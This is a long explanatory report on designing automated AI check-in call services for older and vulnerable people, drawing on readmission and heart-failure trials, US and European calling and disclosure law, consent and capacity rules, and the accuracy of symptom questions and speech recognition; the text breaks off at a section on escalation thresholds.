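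In a hypothetical town, everyone is equally healthy and hospital admissions occur at random, averaging one per person every six months. In any half-year, about 26% of people will have two or more admissions, averaging 2.4 each. In the next half-year, the same people will average 1.0. If a service enrolled them between the two periods, their admissions would fall by 58% even if it did nothing.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a real town some people are sicker than others, so the fall is smaller. If the two periods are otherwise alike, the figure to expect for a selected group is:

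expected later count = μ + r × (x − μ)

μ is the population average, x is the group's average at the time of selection, and r is the correlation between people's counts in one period and the next. In the imaginary town, r is 0. If r were 0.5, the group's average would fall from 2.4 to 1.7, which would still look like a 29% improvement.

The best-known real example comes from Camden, New Jersey, where the non-profit Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and health coaches to help people who kept returning to hospital, an approach called hotspotting. Staff approached patients at the bedside who had been in hospital at least twice in six months and had several chronic illnesses and social problems (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*). Researchers randomised the 800 who agreed, and half got the programme,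 for an average of 120 days.

These patients averaged 2.7 admissions in the six months before they joined. In the next six months, the treated group averaged 1.45 and the usual-care group 1.48. Without the usual-care group, the Coalition could have reported that its programme cut admissions by almost half. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, who published the trial's main result in 2020, found no significant effect on readmission. They pointed out that a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the programme caused a fall of 38 percentage points.

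The selection found people at high risk, since 61.7% of the usual-care group returned to hospital within 180 days, but not people whom the programme could help. Staff completed the planned home visit and doctor's appointment after discharge less than 30% of the time, according to the review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings*. Many patients lacked stable housing or a telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. An outreach agent would have met the same obstacles.

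An earlier study from the same organisation had more hopeful results. Wiest, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Outcomes of a Citywide Campaign to Reduce Medicaid Hospital Readmissions*, followed 1,531 discharges and found fewer readmissions among patients who saw a primary care doctor within seven days. But the study was not randomised, and people who get to an appointment within a week of leaving hospital probably differ from those who don't.

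Yang and colleagues, some of whom work for the Coalition, later looked for a benefit that the trial might have missed among patients who participated fully. They trained a model on the treated group to predict full participation from facts known before randomisation, then applied it to both groups. Among the 156 people it ranked most likely to participate fully, 19.0% of treated patients returned to hospital within 30 days, against 31.2% of those in usual care. After adjustment, the treated patients' odds of readmission were 48% lower, with a confidence interval from 72% to 3% lower. By 180 days the difference in readmissions was no longer statistically significant.

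This is weak evidence of a benefit. The model had learnt from the treated patients, including how fully each took part, so it may have ranked them more accurately than the others. That alone could put unusually healthy treated patients in the top fifth. The researchers also tested several outcomes at several cut-off points.

The reanalysis is more useful for describing who takes part. Compared with all patients in the trial, those most likely to participate were older, more often had stable housing and family support, and had fewer recent admissions (2.0 against 2.7). They were less likely to have a drug or alcohol diagnosis, but more likely to have lung or kidney disease. So the patients with the most hospital stays, whom hotspotting is meant to find, were not the most likely to participate.

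An outreach service would do better to select people with a problem that its responders can treat, as the heart-failure trials suggest, and use recent admissions only to rank people within that group. The service also needs a fair comparison, because people's use of care can fall without it. The Dutch *Hotspotters Project*, a trial among people with problems in several areas of life, will follow participants for two to eight months before they enter the programme, to measure how much their use of care falls by itself.

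### Who agrees to calls and then does not answer

Two studies from Jeongeup, a rural part of South Korea with many older residents, used real call records from CLOVA CareCall. In *Who is left behind?* (2026), Choi, Khor and colleagues studied 2,990 people with an average age of 78, all of whom had agreed to the service. Each person was due 12 or 13 calls over three months. About 335 people (11.2%) never answered a call.

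People with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday activities were more likely never to answer. People who lived with others were too, perhaps because they saw less need for the calls. Among those who answered at least once, people who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression answered more often, which is encouraging for a service aimed at isolated people. How often someone was in touch with family and friends made no clear difference.

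Some people answer check-in calls reliably but say little. In *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls* (2026), Khor and Choi sorted 2,727 users into six types using speech measures such as range of words and amount of silence. The largest group, 24%, answered reliably but said little. Another 12% spoke briefly and hesitantly, and 9% rarely responded. The agent therefore had little information for judging whether something was wrong with close to half of the users. More talkative users tended to be more independent.

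Smartphone owners answered fewer calls in the first study but were more engaged in the second. The first study adjusted for age, health and income and counted missed calls, while the second compared the six types directly and also measured the conversation. Both results could be true if smartphone owners skip more calls but talk more freely when they pick up.

Neither study reports how many of the silent or absent users were in trouble, and both leave out everyone who refused the service. Even so, the number of people enrolled overstates the number reached, most of all among poorer and frailer people. A council should therefore count answered calls separately for these groups. Khor and Choi recommend checking whether the service suits a person before it starts. Staff could do this with a practice call while they are with the person. People who can't manage the practice call need a visitor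 or a human caller.

### Unrequested offers to people with suicidal thoughts

A large American trial gives reason for caution about putting people on a call list because they have thoughts of suicide. Gregory Simon and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2022) randomised almost 19,000 outpatients in four health systems who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire. One group was offered care management, in which trained staff sent online messages, asked about risk and helped people stay in treatment. A second was offered a short online course in coping skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. The third got usual care.

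Over 18 months, 172 people in the care-management group harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 206 in the skills-course group and 162 in usual care. The groups were almost equal in size. Compared with usual care, the risk was 7% higher with care management (interval from 16% lower to 37% higher) and 29% higher with the skills course (interval from 2% to 64% higher). The increase with the course could be due to chance, because the lower end of its interval is close to zero, but there was no sign in the trial that either offer prevented self-harm.

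With ethics board approval, the researchers selected patients from health records and randomised them before asking for consent. Patients could ignore or refuse an offer, and the researchers did not contact the usual-care group. Only about 31% took up care management and 39% took up the course. This design measured what happens when a health system offers help to everyone who qualifies, whereas the Camden trial measured effects only among people who had agreed to take part.

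Under the protocol *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (2016), care managers receive regular supervision and 14 hours of initial training. The team did not plan to review the content of the care managers' messages and calls in detail, so it would be hard to tell whether some of these contacts did harm.

These offers came mostly by online message and didn't involve AI, so the result doesn't carry over directly to check-in calls. But it does mean we can't assume an unrequested offer is harmless. An outreach service should not enrol people because they have suicidal thoughts unless a mental health team runs the response and a trial counts self-harm in both groups.

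### US rules on automated calls

The main US law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling by the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), classifies AI voices that resemble human ones as artificial. A caller using such a voice therefore needs the person's prior consent, unless the call is for an emergency or falls under an exemption. The FCC refused to make an exception for technology that works like a live agent, so a fluent outreach agent is under the same restrictions as a recorded message.

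People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. A service that phoned 500 people twice a week without valid consent could owe $500,000 for each week of calls.

Exemptions from the consent requirement depend on who is calling and what kind of phone they call. The table lists the calls each caller may make without consent under *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR, the government's regularly updated but unofficial online text of federal regulations.

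| Phone | Health-care provider | Council or charity |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | One short call a day, up to three a week, for listed purposes | None |
| Home landline | One call a day, up to three a week | Three in any 30 days |
| Patient's room in a hospital, care home or similar place | None | None |

The purposes listed in the health-care exemption for calls to mobiles include wellness check-ups and follow-up after discharge to prevent readmission, but check-in calls may not meet its conditions. The patient must have provided the number, the call must be free to the patient, and it should generally last no more than a minute. CareCall's calls average a minute and a half. Banks making fraud alerts may take longer if they need the customer's answers, but the health-care exemption has no such allowance. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, also describes the exemption as covering calls with some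 urgency and a treatment purpose, which a weekly chat with someone who is well may lack. Daily calls exceed the weekly limit for every kind of phone.

A US service should therefore get consent, which doesn't have to be in writing if the call contains no advertising. For landlines, the FCC lets callers exceed the limits with spoken or written consent. According to HIPAA Journal, a patient who gives a provider a phone number consents to calls for purposes such as follow-up after discharge. That may satisfy the TCPA, but someone who wrote a number on a hospital form years ago is unlikely to expect an automated call about their mood. EPIC, a privacy group, told the FCC that many calls with artificial voices are simple notices, such as appointment times, but that interactive AI calls need explicit consent and a disclosure during the call.

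The rules on stopping calls changed on 25 November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). Callers previously had to accept a stop request made in any reasonable way. They can now name a single method, such as a website, as long as they disclose it clearly in the call. They can also apply a request only to the kind of call that prompted it, so a patient who stops appointment reminders may still receive check-in calls.

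An older person who tells the agent "please don't ring me again" might therefore not have legally withdrawn consent, if the caller had named a website as the only method. The September draft of the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) keeps the stricter rules for calls made under an exemption, which must let the person opt out during the call. For calls that rest on consent, the caller has up to ten business days to comply, which could mean four more calls for someone called twice a week. The FCC is asking whether to shorten that period, but a decent service will stop calling at once, however the person asks.

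Federal rules require a caller using an artificial voice to identify the responsible organisation at the start of the call, but not to say that the voice is artificial. The FCC proposed a disclosure rule in 2024. A bill before Congress would also require disclosure in robocalls that use AI to emulate a person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*.

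### Disclosure rules in California, the EU and the UK

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. In a phone call, the agent must say at the start and end that AI generated the communication, and the patient must get clear instructions for reaching a person. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt, but a clinician can't review a live conversation in advance. The law doesn't cover calls that only schedule appointments or deal with bills. Texas and Utah have disclosure laws with different triggers, so disclosing on every call is simpler for a national service.

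Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to ensure people are clearly informed that they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the first interaction begins, unless that is obvious. A city council buying such a system should therefore write the wording of this notice into the contract. If the system infers emotions from people's voices, as the software in Khor and Choi's study did, the council itself must tell the people it calls that the system does this.

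The UK has no general equivalent of Article 50. Its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations ban automated marketing calls without prior consent, but a check-in call that promotes nothing is not marketing. Offering a paid alarm pendant during the call could make it marketing. Data protection law still requires the service to explain what it collects and who sees it, and sets extra conditions for health information. A public body may be able to rely on its official duties as the legal basis, without asking for consent.

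| Law | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US TCPA | Consent or an exemption, the caller's identity, a way to stop | Whether the agent must say it is a machine, and who learns the answers |
| California AB 3030 | AI disclosure at the start and end, and a route to a person | Calls by councils and charities, and whether anyone reviews the call |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure by the first interaction | Whether the person agreed to the calls, and what follows a worrying answer |
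| UK call regulations | Prior consent for automated marketing | Check-in calls that contain no marketing |

### What the person has to agree to

None of these laws makes a caller explain, before the first call, that an honest answer might bring a police officer to the door. Yet that matters more to many people than whether the voice is artificial. Consent to an outreach service should cover what the machine will ask, when a person looks at the answers, who else will hear about them and what may happen next. A member of staff, ideally someone the person already knows, could put it like this:

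> "We can arrange for a computer program, not a person, to phone you regularly to see how you are. It would ring on Tuesdays and Thursdays at about ten and ask about your health, your meals and any falls. We record the calls and keep the recordings for six months. Nobody listens while you are talking, but a nurse reads a summary by four o'clock that day. If you need help urgently, ring 999 and don't wait for us. If something worries the nurse, the nurse will phone you, and may speak to your doctor. We would also ring your daughter, but only if you agree. If we can't reach you, someone may come to your home. If we think you are in danger, that could be the police, and they might force the door. You can say yes to some of this and no to the rest. To stop, tell the program 'no more calls', or ring me on this number. Your other care stays the same. Can you tell me, in your own words, what would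 happen if you told the program you'd had a fall?"

The last question checks understanding better than "Is that all right?", to which most people politely say yes. The warning about urgent help is included because people may assume that someone is listening. Tele-HF told its patients to contact their doctors directly because of the same concern. Staff should leave a written copy in large print.

The mention of the police needs thought before anyone reads it aloud, because police visits can frighten people and some have had bad experiences with officers. Offering a neighbour with a key as an alternative may persuade someone who would otherwise refuse. The service should not promise that the police will never come, because it can't control what an emergency service does.

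Recording also needs its own sentence. Some US states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording.

On every call, the agent should repeat who it is calling for, that it is a machine, and how to stop the calls. It should confirm whom it is speaking to before it mentions health, because phone numbers get reassigned. The FCC keeps a database of reassigned numbers that US callers can check.

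People have good reason to be suspicious of unexpected AI voices. When the FCC issued its 2024 ruling, one commissioner warned of fraudsters who clone a grandchild's voice to ask for money. Associated Press' *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026) reported that the FCC was considering looser rules for political calls too. Staff should tell people which number the calls will come from and that the agent will never ask for money or bank details.

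### When the person's capacity is in doubt

A service for older people will phone some who are losing the ability to understand what they agreed to. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff in England and Wales must presume that an adult can decide, and must judge each decision separately. Someone lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up or communicate a choice. They need to retain the information only long enough to decide, so a person with early dementia can give valid consent and still be confused when the call comes the next day.

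Forgetting an agreement to be called doesn't cancel it, but a confused person gains little from the call and may be frightened by it. If someone repeatedly asks who is calling or denies having agreed, a member of staff should visit and ask for consent again. It would also be sensible to renew consent every six months and after any hospital stay, since illness can change a person's capacity and wishes.

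Relatives often ask for the service, and many assume they can consent on the person's behalf. In England and Wales, a daughter can't consent for a mother who is able to decide. If the mother can't decide, the daughter can consent only with legal authority, such as a registered lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. Otherwise staff have to decide in the mother's best interests, taking account of her known wishes and consulting the family. It helps to ask people, while they can still decide, whether they would want the calls to continue if they lose that ability. In the US, the rules on who may decide for someone else vary by state.

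The US exemption for health-care calls to mobiles applies only to numbers that the patient provided, so one supplied by a son or daughter doesn't qualify. The October 2026 order relaxed a similar condition for banks' fraud alerts but not for health calls.

Staff should stop the calls if the person objects or becomes distressed, even if someone with the authority to agree on their behalf has done so. The calls are meant to look after the person, and regular calls that frighten them do harm.

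### Refusing help and withdrawing consent

The hardest case is when someone says, "I've had chest pain since last night, but don't tell anyone." The agent can't settle this, and it should not promise secrecy to get a fuller answer. If the person was clearly told at enrolment that a nurse sees every worrying answer, the agent can remind them of that and pass the case to the nurse. Telling a family member, such as a daughter, is a separate decision, and if the person has already refused to allow it, the agent should respect that.

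The nurse then has to respect the right of an adult with capacity to refuse treatment, even unwisely. The nurse can explain the danger, offer a choice of help and ask to call again later. Local law and the service's safeguarding policy can justify going further if there are doubts about the person's capacity, signs that someone else is controlling them, or an immediate threat to life. The service should write these exceptions down before launch so that nobody has to decide on them during a call.

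If a person gives a worrying answer and then says "stop calling me", the service should end the automated calls immediately, but a human should still follow up the answer once. The TCPA's limits on artificial voices do not prevent a nurse from dialling the number and talking. If the person tells the nurse to leave them alone, the nurse should normally stop too, subject to the same exceptions.

A person who stops answering may have withdrawn without saying so, or may have fallen. Because a missed call can be treated as a warning sign, the service must ask people at enrolment what they want it to do when they don't pick up. People who are tired of the calls also need an easy way to say so, or a stranger may be sent to their home because they ignored the phone.

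### Opt-in or opt-out

An opt-in service calls only people who have agreed, while an opt-out service tells people about the calls and starts them unless someone objects. The argument for opt-out is that it reaches more people. When England's Whole System Demonstrator wrote to eligible patients, only about one in five took part. At that rate, 1,000 letters would produce about 210 participants. If 10% refused an opt-out service, it would start with 900. If the same share of people never answered as in Jeongeup, the opt-in service would speak to about 190 people and the opt-out service to about 800.

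The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of opt-out. The Whole System Demonstrator asked people to accept monitoring equipment and join a trial, which is a bigger request than a phone call. The people in Jeongeup had agreed to be called, and people who had merely not objected would probably answer less often. Still, people who are depressed, confused or unable to deal with letters are the least likely to return a form, so an opt-in service that relies on forms will miss many of those it was set up to find.

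However, failing to reply is poor evidence that someone wants a machine to ring twice a week, record the answers and perhaps send a stranger to the house. Under EU and UK data protection law, silence isn't consent, although a public body may have another legal basis. In the United States, an opt-out letter from a council would not make calls to mobiles lawful. The Simon trial adds a practical worry, because it began with an unrequested offer and found no benefit and possible harm. An opt-out service would also skip the conversation in which staff might notice that someone is confused, can't hear well on the phone, or has a relative who shouldn't receive alerts.

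It is better to make the first human contact opt-out and the automated calls opt-in. Staff write to everyone on the list, then phone or visit those who haven't refused and go through the call script with them. These conversations account for most of the cost, and a commissioner who can't pay for them probably can't pay for the response to the calls either. Where the law allows it, opt-out is easier to defend for a single automated message that asks for nothing, such as a heat-wave warning.

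## Choosing the questions: what a call can and cannot detect

Whatever the agent asks, the recorded answer is a noisy signal, because the person has to notice a problem, remember it and be willing to mention it, and the software has to recognize and interpret the words correctly. Even an honest, accurately recorded answer may poorly predict how the person will be the following week. Researchers have measured this last weakness best in people with heart failure.

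### Weight gain

Doctors commonly ask people with heart failure to weigh themselves every morning, and an agent can easily ask for that weight. *Intrathoracic Impedance vs Daily Weight Monitoring for Predicting Worsening Heart Failure Events* (Abraham, Compton and colleagues, 2011) tested how much warning it gives. The study, FAST, followed 156 people whose implanted heart devices also measured the chest's electrical resistance, the signal used in DOT-HF. Neither patients nor doctors saw the sensor's readings.

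The weight rule flagged anyone who gained 3 pounds (1.4 kg) in a day or 5 pounds (2.3 kg) in three days. Over about a year and a half, the patients had 65 episodes of worsening heart failure. The weight rule warned of 23% of these episodes in the 30 days before they happened, and the sensor warned of 76%. The weight rule also produced more false alarms, 4.3 per patient per year compared with 1.9 for the sensor. Patients averaged only about one episode every three years, so the weight rule produced nearly 60 false alarms for every episode it caught, and the sensor about eight.

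Part of the gap comes from missing data, since patients weighed themselves on only 76% of days. Regular calls might reduce that part. The gap also varies between studies. *Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients* describes a comparison in 45 patients in which a weight rule caught 44% of episodes and an implanted sensor caught 83%.

*Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues, 2016) tested the rules that medical guidelines recommend. The study followed 91 patients in Germany and Spain for an average of ten months and counted how often each rule flagged a patient in the fortnight before a heart failure admission and in all other fortnights.

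| Rule | Flagged fortnights that ended in admission | Flagged other fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 2 lb (0.9 kg) in a day | 67% | 44% |
| Gain of more than 2 kg in three days | 13% | 13% |
| Gain of more than 4 lb (1.8 kg) in a week | 27% | 13% |
| Recent average weight well above long-term average | 20% | 3% |

The second rule, which European guidelines recommend, flagged the two kinds of fortnight equally often, so its flags did not help staff tell them apart. The last rule was the most useful, which suggests that a service should keep every reading and look at the trend. But only 15 admissions had enough earlier weight readings to be counted, so 13% is only two admissions.

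Weight may miss worsening heart failure because people who are getting worse often eat less and lose muscle and fat while they retain water, so their weight barely changes. The warning can also come too late. Fudim, a cardiologist who has studied a scale that estimates fluid as well as weight, says in Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Scale That Measures Fluid Retention Improves Prediction of Heart Failure Events* that by the time a patient phones about a 3-pound gain, it is often too late to stop the decline.

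A better sensor doesn't guarantee better health either. DOT-HF's alarm led to more admissions. The American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026) reports a trial in which acting on alerts from an implanted monitor brought no significant benefit.

### One question that predicted readmission

Asking people how they feel can be more informative than weighing them. *Predicting readmission of heart failure patients using automated follow-up calls* (Inouye, Bouras and colleagues, 2015) covers 1,095 people with heart failure who had gone home from a hospital in West Virginia. They received a recorded call within two days and another a week later, and answered on the keypad. The researchers analysed the answers to one question, "How are you feeling compared to when you were discharged from the hospital?"

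| Answer on the second call | People | Returned to hospital within 30 days of discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 412 | 13% |
| About the same | 152 | 24% |
| Worse or much worse | 58 | 43% |

The same question was much less useful on the first call, when 18% of those who felt better later returned to hospital, against 27% of those who felt the same and 22% of those who felt worse. Among people who answered both times, 37% of those whose answer got worse returned, compared with 14% of those whose answer stayed the same and 16% of those whose answer improved.

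A hospital could use these answers to decide whom a nurse should phone first, but it would miss most of the patients who return. Of the 244 patients who returned, 25 had said on the second call that they felt worse, 53 had said they felt better, and 129 had not answered the question.

The researchers didn't know the dates of the readmissions, so some people who said they felt worse may already have been back in hospital. That would make the question look more predictive than it was. Some of the researchers worked for CipherHealth, which helped design the calls. The study didn't test whether phoning the people who felt worse would have kept any of them out of hospital, and Tele-HF, which asked a similar question daily, gives little reason to assume it would.

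People who never answered the question returned more often than those who did (27% versus 21%), which supports treating a missing answer as a weak warning sign.

### Why symptom questions raise so many flags

People with a chronic illness have symptoms on ordinary days too. In the French trial ECOST-CRT, 328 people with implanted devices that coordinate the heartbeat received text questionnaires about heart-failure symptoms, monthly and whenever the device detected certain changes. Patients reported at least one symptom in about a quarter of the 7,662 questionnaires (Klein, Kouakam and colleagues, 2024, *Comprehensive vs. standard remote monitoring of cardiac resynchronization devices in heart failure*). Only 31 questionnaires led to a clinic visit or an admission.

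Patients reported symptoms no more often when the device had detected a change (24.8%) than in the routine monthly questionnaires (25.4%). Doctors could have missed real warnings, so the low number of visits doesn't prove that the other answers were harmless. But the monitored group did no better overall. In it, 23.3% died or went into hospital with worsening heart failure, compared with 18.3% of the comparison group. COVID-19 cut the trial short, and this difference could be due to chance.

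Longer questionnaires have the same difficulty. In *Fluid status assessment in heart failure patients* (2024), Gingele, Beckers and colleagues gave 17 questions to 103 people in a Dutch clinic's waiting room. Nurses who hadn't seen the scores judged that 22 of these patients were getting worse. The questionnaire flagged 17 of those 22, but also 33 others. The people it misclassified tended to have more severe heart failure, probably because breathlessness on light effort was normal for them. Most services hope to predict admissions, which is harder than detecting someone's condition on the day.

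Answers to the question about weight gain had almost no relationship to the other answers. Among patients who were getting worse, the best-fitting question was whether breathlessness was worse than usual.

But asking only about change can miss people who are always very ill. Cartledge, Maddison and colleagues (2020), in *The Utility of Predicting Hospitalizations Among Patients With Heart Failure Using mHealth*, visited 29 high-risk patients in Melbourne twice a week for a month, and 10 of them went into hospital with heart failure. Those 10 had been severely breathless throughout, and their breathlessness varied little. The combination of severe breathlessness in general, when lying flat and when bending over predicted admission with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 73%. Weight did not clearly differ between the patients who were admitted and those who were not. With so few patients,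 these figures could easily change in a larger study.

*Assessing Hospital Readmission Risk Factors in Heart Failure Patients* found no clear link between readmission and reports of breathlessness, tiredness, cough or pain. However, it gives its final model an area under the curve of 0.21, which is worse than guessing and suggests a mistake in the model or the reporting, so the result is weak evidence either way.

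Symptom questions work better when the problem is common and the nurse has a clear use for the answer. In *Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care*, nurses reviewed 214 alerts from an AI follow-up service for people having chemotherapy and judged that 187 needed further assessment or follow-up. That is a positive predictive value of 87%, although it is much easier to predict that a patient needs follow-up than that they will go into hospital.

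### What longer answers reveal

A council phoning people who live alone is usually looking for something vaguer than fluid in the lungs, such as pain, loneliness or giving up. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* study of transcripts from two public check-in services in Seoul during 2024. One service used a large language model that could hold an open conversation, and the other followed fixed rules.

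The researchers divided people into high-engagement and low-engagement groups by the length of their replies, measured in *eojeol*, the units between spaces in written Korean (often a word with its grammatical endings). The high-engagement group averaged 1.36 units per turn and the low-engagement group 0.50. After adjustment for the amount of text, words for pain, anxiety and resignation were 2.7 to 3.4 times as frequent in the high-engagement group, or roughly seven to nine times as frequent per turn. Polite thanks were about equally common in both groups.

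The result about thanks is the most useful for designing a service. If people who describe pain and people who say almost nothing thank the agent equally often, "I'm fine, thank you" shouldn't count as evidence that someone is well.

The other results are harder to interpret. The gap in reply length comes from the way the researchers formed the groups, so it isn't a finding. Giving long replies may lead people to reveal distress, but people in distress may also have more to talk about. The study compared what people said with other things they said, so it can't show how many people in the quiet group were in pain and didn't mention it.

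People using the language-model service were more likely to be in the high-engagement group, as were women and older people. Yesil concludes that rigid scripts suppress signs of distress, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two services, so the services may have had different kinds of users. Yesil acknowledges that the study doesn't show that open conversation improves health.

Even the talkative group gave very short answers. In the low-engagement group, if 0.50 is a plain average of words per turn, at least half of the turns contained no words. Some of those people may have stayed silent, and the software may have failed to recognise what others said.

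### What people leave out

Some people play down their problems because they don't want to be a nuisance, or because they think a machine's question deserves a routine reply. Others may hide a fall because they expect a daughter to hear about it and start talking about a care home. The risk of underreporting is greatest with questions about falls, cooking, washing and money, because the answers bear on whether a person can go on living alone.

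An agent can't remove people's fear of losing their independence if they report a fall, but staff can avoid adding to it by responding with help that protects independence, such as a grab rail. To find out how much people leave out on calls, a nurse or visitor can ask a random sample of them the same questions within a day of the call and compare the answers.

*Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (2025), by a team building an AI intake interview for depression, warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully. Painful illness, poor sleep and past self-harm can point to a higher risk, so the person reviewing the call needs to know about them. A "no" to the direct question should not outweigh other warning signs.

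Some problems are also hard for people to notice in themselves. In *Development, psychometric evaluation, and initial feasibility assessment of a symptom tracker*, a cardiac nurse reviewing a draft symptom list objected to including confusion and fainting because patients would find them difficult to report.

### Speech recognition errors

Even a candid answer doesn't help if the speech recognition software gets the words wrong. Background noise, phone lines, soft voices, strong accents, and speech slurred by a stroke or Parkinson's disease all make recognition harder, so errors may be most common among the people the service most needs to understand.

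Suppliers usually express accuracy as a word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Software with a low word error rate can still make serious mistakes. If someone says "I have not fallen this week" and the software drops "not", the error rate is only one word in six, or 17%, but the meaning is reversed. Dropping "um, in the" from "I fell in the, um, in the kitchen" gives a higher error rate, 38%, without changing the meaning. A buyer should ask how often the software gets the answer to each important question wrong, and should measure this on recordings of the people on its own list, with separate results for those with accents or impaired speech.

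Small error rates matter because most people have nothing to report. In an invented example, an agent asks 1,000 people whether they have fallen, 20 of them have, and everyone answers honestly. If the software records the opposite of what was said in 3% of answers, it flags about 19 real falls and 29 that never happened. Most of its flags are then wrong, and some of the real falls may not need a response.

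If the agent reads the answer back ("I heard that you fell. Is that right?") to everyone recorded as having fallen, and errors on the second answer are equally rare, false reports drop from 29 to about one. This step also wrongly discards about one in 30 real falls. This calculation assumes the two errors are independent, but software that misunderstands an accent once will probably do so again. The agent should therefore let people confirm by pressing a key, and pass the case to a person if the spoken answer and the keypress disagree.

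### Signs of cognitive decline

The way people speak may carry information about memory and thinking even when their answers don't. *Estimation of the Cognitive Functioning of the Elderly by AI Agents* describes a British study in which people with mild cognitive impairment spoke to a virtual agent for less time than healthy people did. 이 (2026), in *NH농협생명 '안심돌봄 콜' 운영*, describes a pilot by the South Korean insurer NH NongHyup Life, in which nurses make check-in calls and AI analyses the language for changes in cognitive health. The insurer plans a full launch in early 2027.

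Short answers can come from hearing loss, depression, a bad line or boredom as well as from cognitive decline. Comparing people's answers with those from their own earlier calls is safer than comparing them with other people's, but a change should only prompt a proper assessment. It shouldn't go on anyone's record as a suspected diagnosis.

People who already have dementia may have forgotten yesterday's fall. In *LLM-enhanced Health Monitoring and Intervention for People with Dementia*, Kim, Won and Jung (2026) used 13,000 utterances from 108 older people with dementia to develop software that searches for words such as "pain", "fall" and "sleep", then uses a language model to interpret them. They give no figures for how accurately it detects health problems, and they report that conversations with such agents often lack the engagement needed to extract useful information. For these people,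 the agent should ask about the present ("Does anything hurt now?"), and a carer or visitor should report what the person may have forgotten.

### Fixed scripts or open conversation

With a fixed script, everyone gets the same questions in the same words, so staff can compare this week's answers with last week's. But the call can detect only problems its designers thought to ask about. *Exploring the Waveform Characteristics of Tidal Breathing Carbon Dioxide*, a study protocol, includes an automated phone line that asks people with heart failure yes-or-no questions about breathlessness, chest tightness, tiredness and swollen legs. Staff phone only if the person says yes to all four, so someone with chest tightness and severe breathlessness but normal legs gets no call.

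Open conversation can bring up things nobody planned to ask about, such as a broken boiler. It also makes answers harder to compare, because a language model may switch between "Have you fallen?" and "You haven't fallen, have you?", which invite different replies. An agent that talks freely can also make false statements.

Choosing topics at random makes comparison even harder. The agent in the Seoul National University trial picks its few questions at random, according to the ISRCTN entry. If it asks an average of two questions per call, each of its eight topics comes up about once every two weeks, so a person who stops taking their medicine could go that long without being asked about it.

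Longer conversations aren't necessarily more informative. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,415 calls by an agent from Hippocratic AI, where several of them worked. Calls were about two and a half minutes longer for each remembered detail the agent mentioned, but only half a minute longer among completed calls. Longer calls may also lead to more mentions, because they give the agent more chances to bring something up. Patients were no more satisfied, and the study didn't measure whether the agent found more problems.

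Most services should use both fixed and open questions. The agent can ask a few fixed questions on every call, in wording that the supplier can't change without the service's agreement, and then invite the person to talk about anything else. The fixed part should be short, because people tire of repetitive questions. Fiolet and Szymanski (2024) suggest in *Chances and challenges of questionnaires in heart failure care* that fewer questions might have worked as well as the 17 in the Dutch study.

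### Wording the questions

The table applies these findings to a check-in call. A service should test the wording with some of the people it will call.

| Instead of | Ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "How are you?" | "Compared with last Tuesday, do you feel better, worse or about the same?" | The first question invites a polite reply. |
| "Are you short of breath?" | "Are you more short of breath than usual?" and then "Are you breathless lying flat, or putting on your socks?" | The first part detects change, and the second finds people who are always very breathless. |
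| "Are you eating well?" | "What did you have for dinner yesterday?" | A specific answer is harder to give out of politeness. |
| "Have you had a fall?" | "Since Tuesday, have you slipped, tripped or ended up on the floor?" | Some people don't count a slip as a fall. |

When the agent asks whether someone feels better or worse, it should name a day to compare with. Staff should look at the latest answer as well as the trend, because the trend shows no change when someone feels much worse on two calls in a row.

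A measurement can add to a person's answer if someone has a use for it, but the agent should ask the person to repeat any surprising one. In *Evaluation of a New Telemedicine System for Early Detection of Cardiac Instability*, 11 patients had a false heart-failure alert, and 5 of them had taken inaccurate measurements, especially of weight. The agent can ask whether the person weighed themselves before breakfast on their usual scale, and ask them to do it again.

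When an answer is worrying, the second question should find out how bad the problem is. *Patient-centered disease management (PCDM) for heart failure* describes an automated system that asks patients who report breathlessness to rate its severity. For someone who lives alone, "Can you get to the front door?" may be more useful than a severity rating. The agent shouldn't keep asking questions if the first answer already describes an emergency, such as severe chest pain.

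Every call can end by asking "Would you like a person to phone you?" A yes requires no interpretation of symptoms or tone of voice, and staff should phone back even if every other answer was reassuring.

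## Setting the escalation threshold

The escalation threshold is the estimated probability of trouble above which a service escalates a case. The service has to set one because any answer can mislead. A supplier may offer a default, but the right number depends on what the responders can do and how quickly, which the supplier doesn't know.

### The formula

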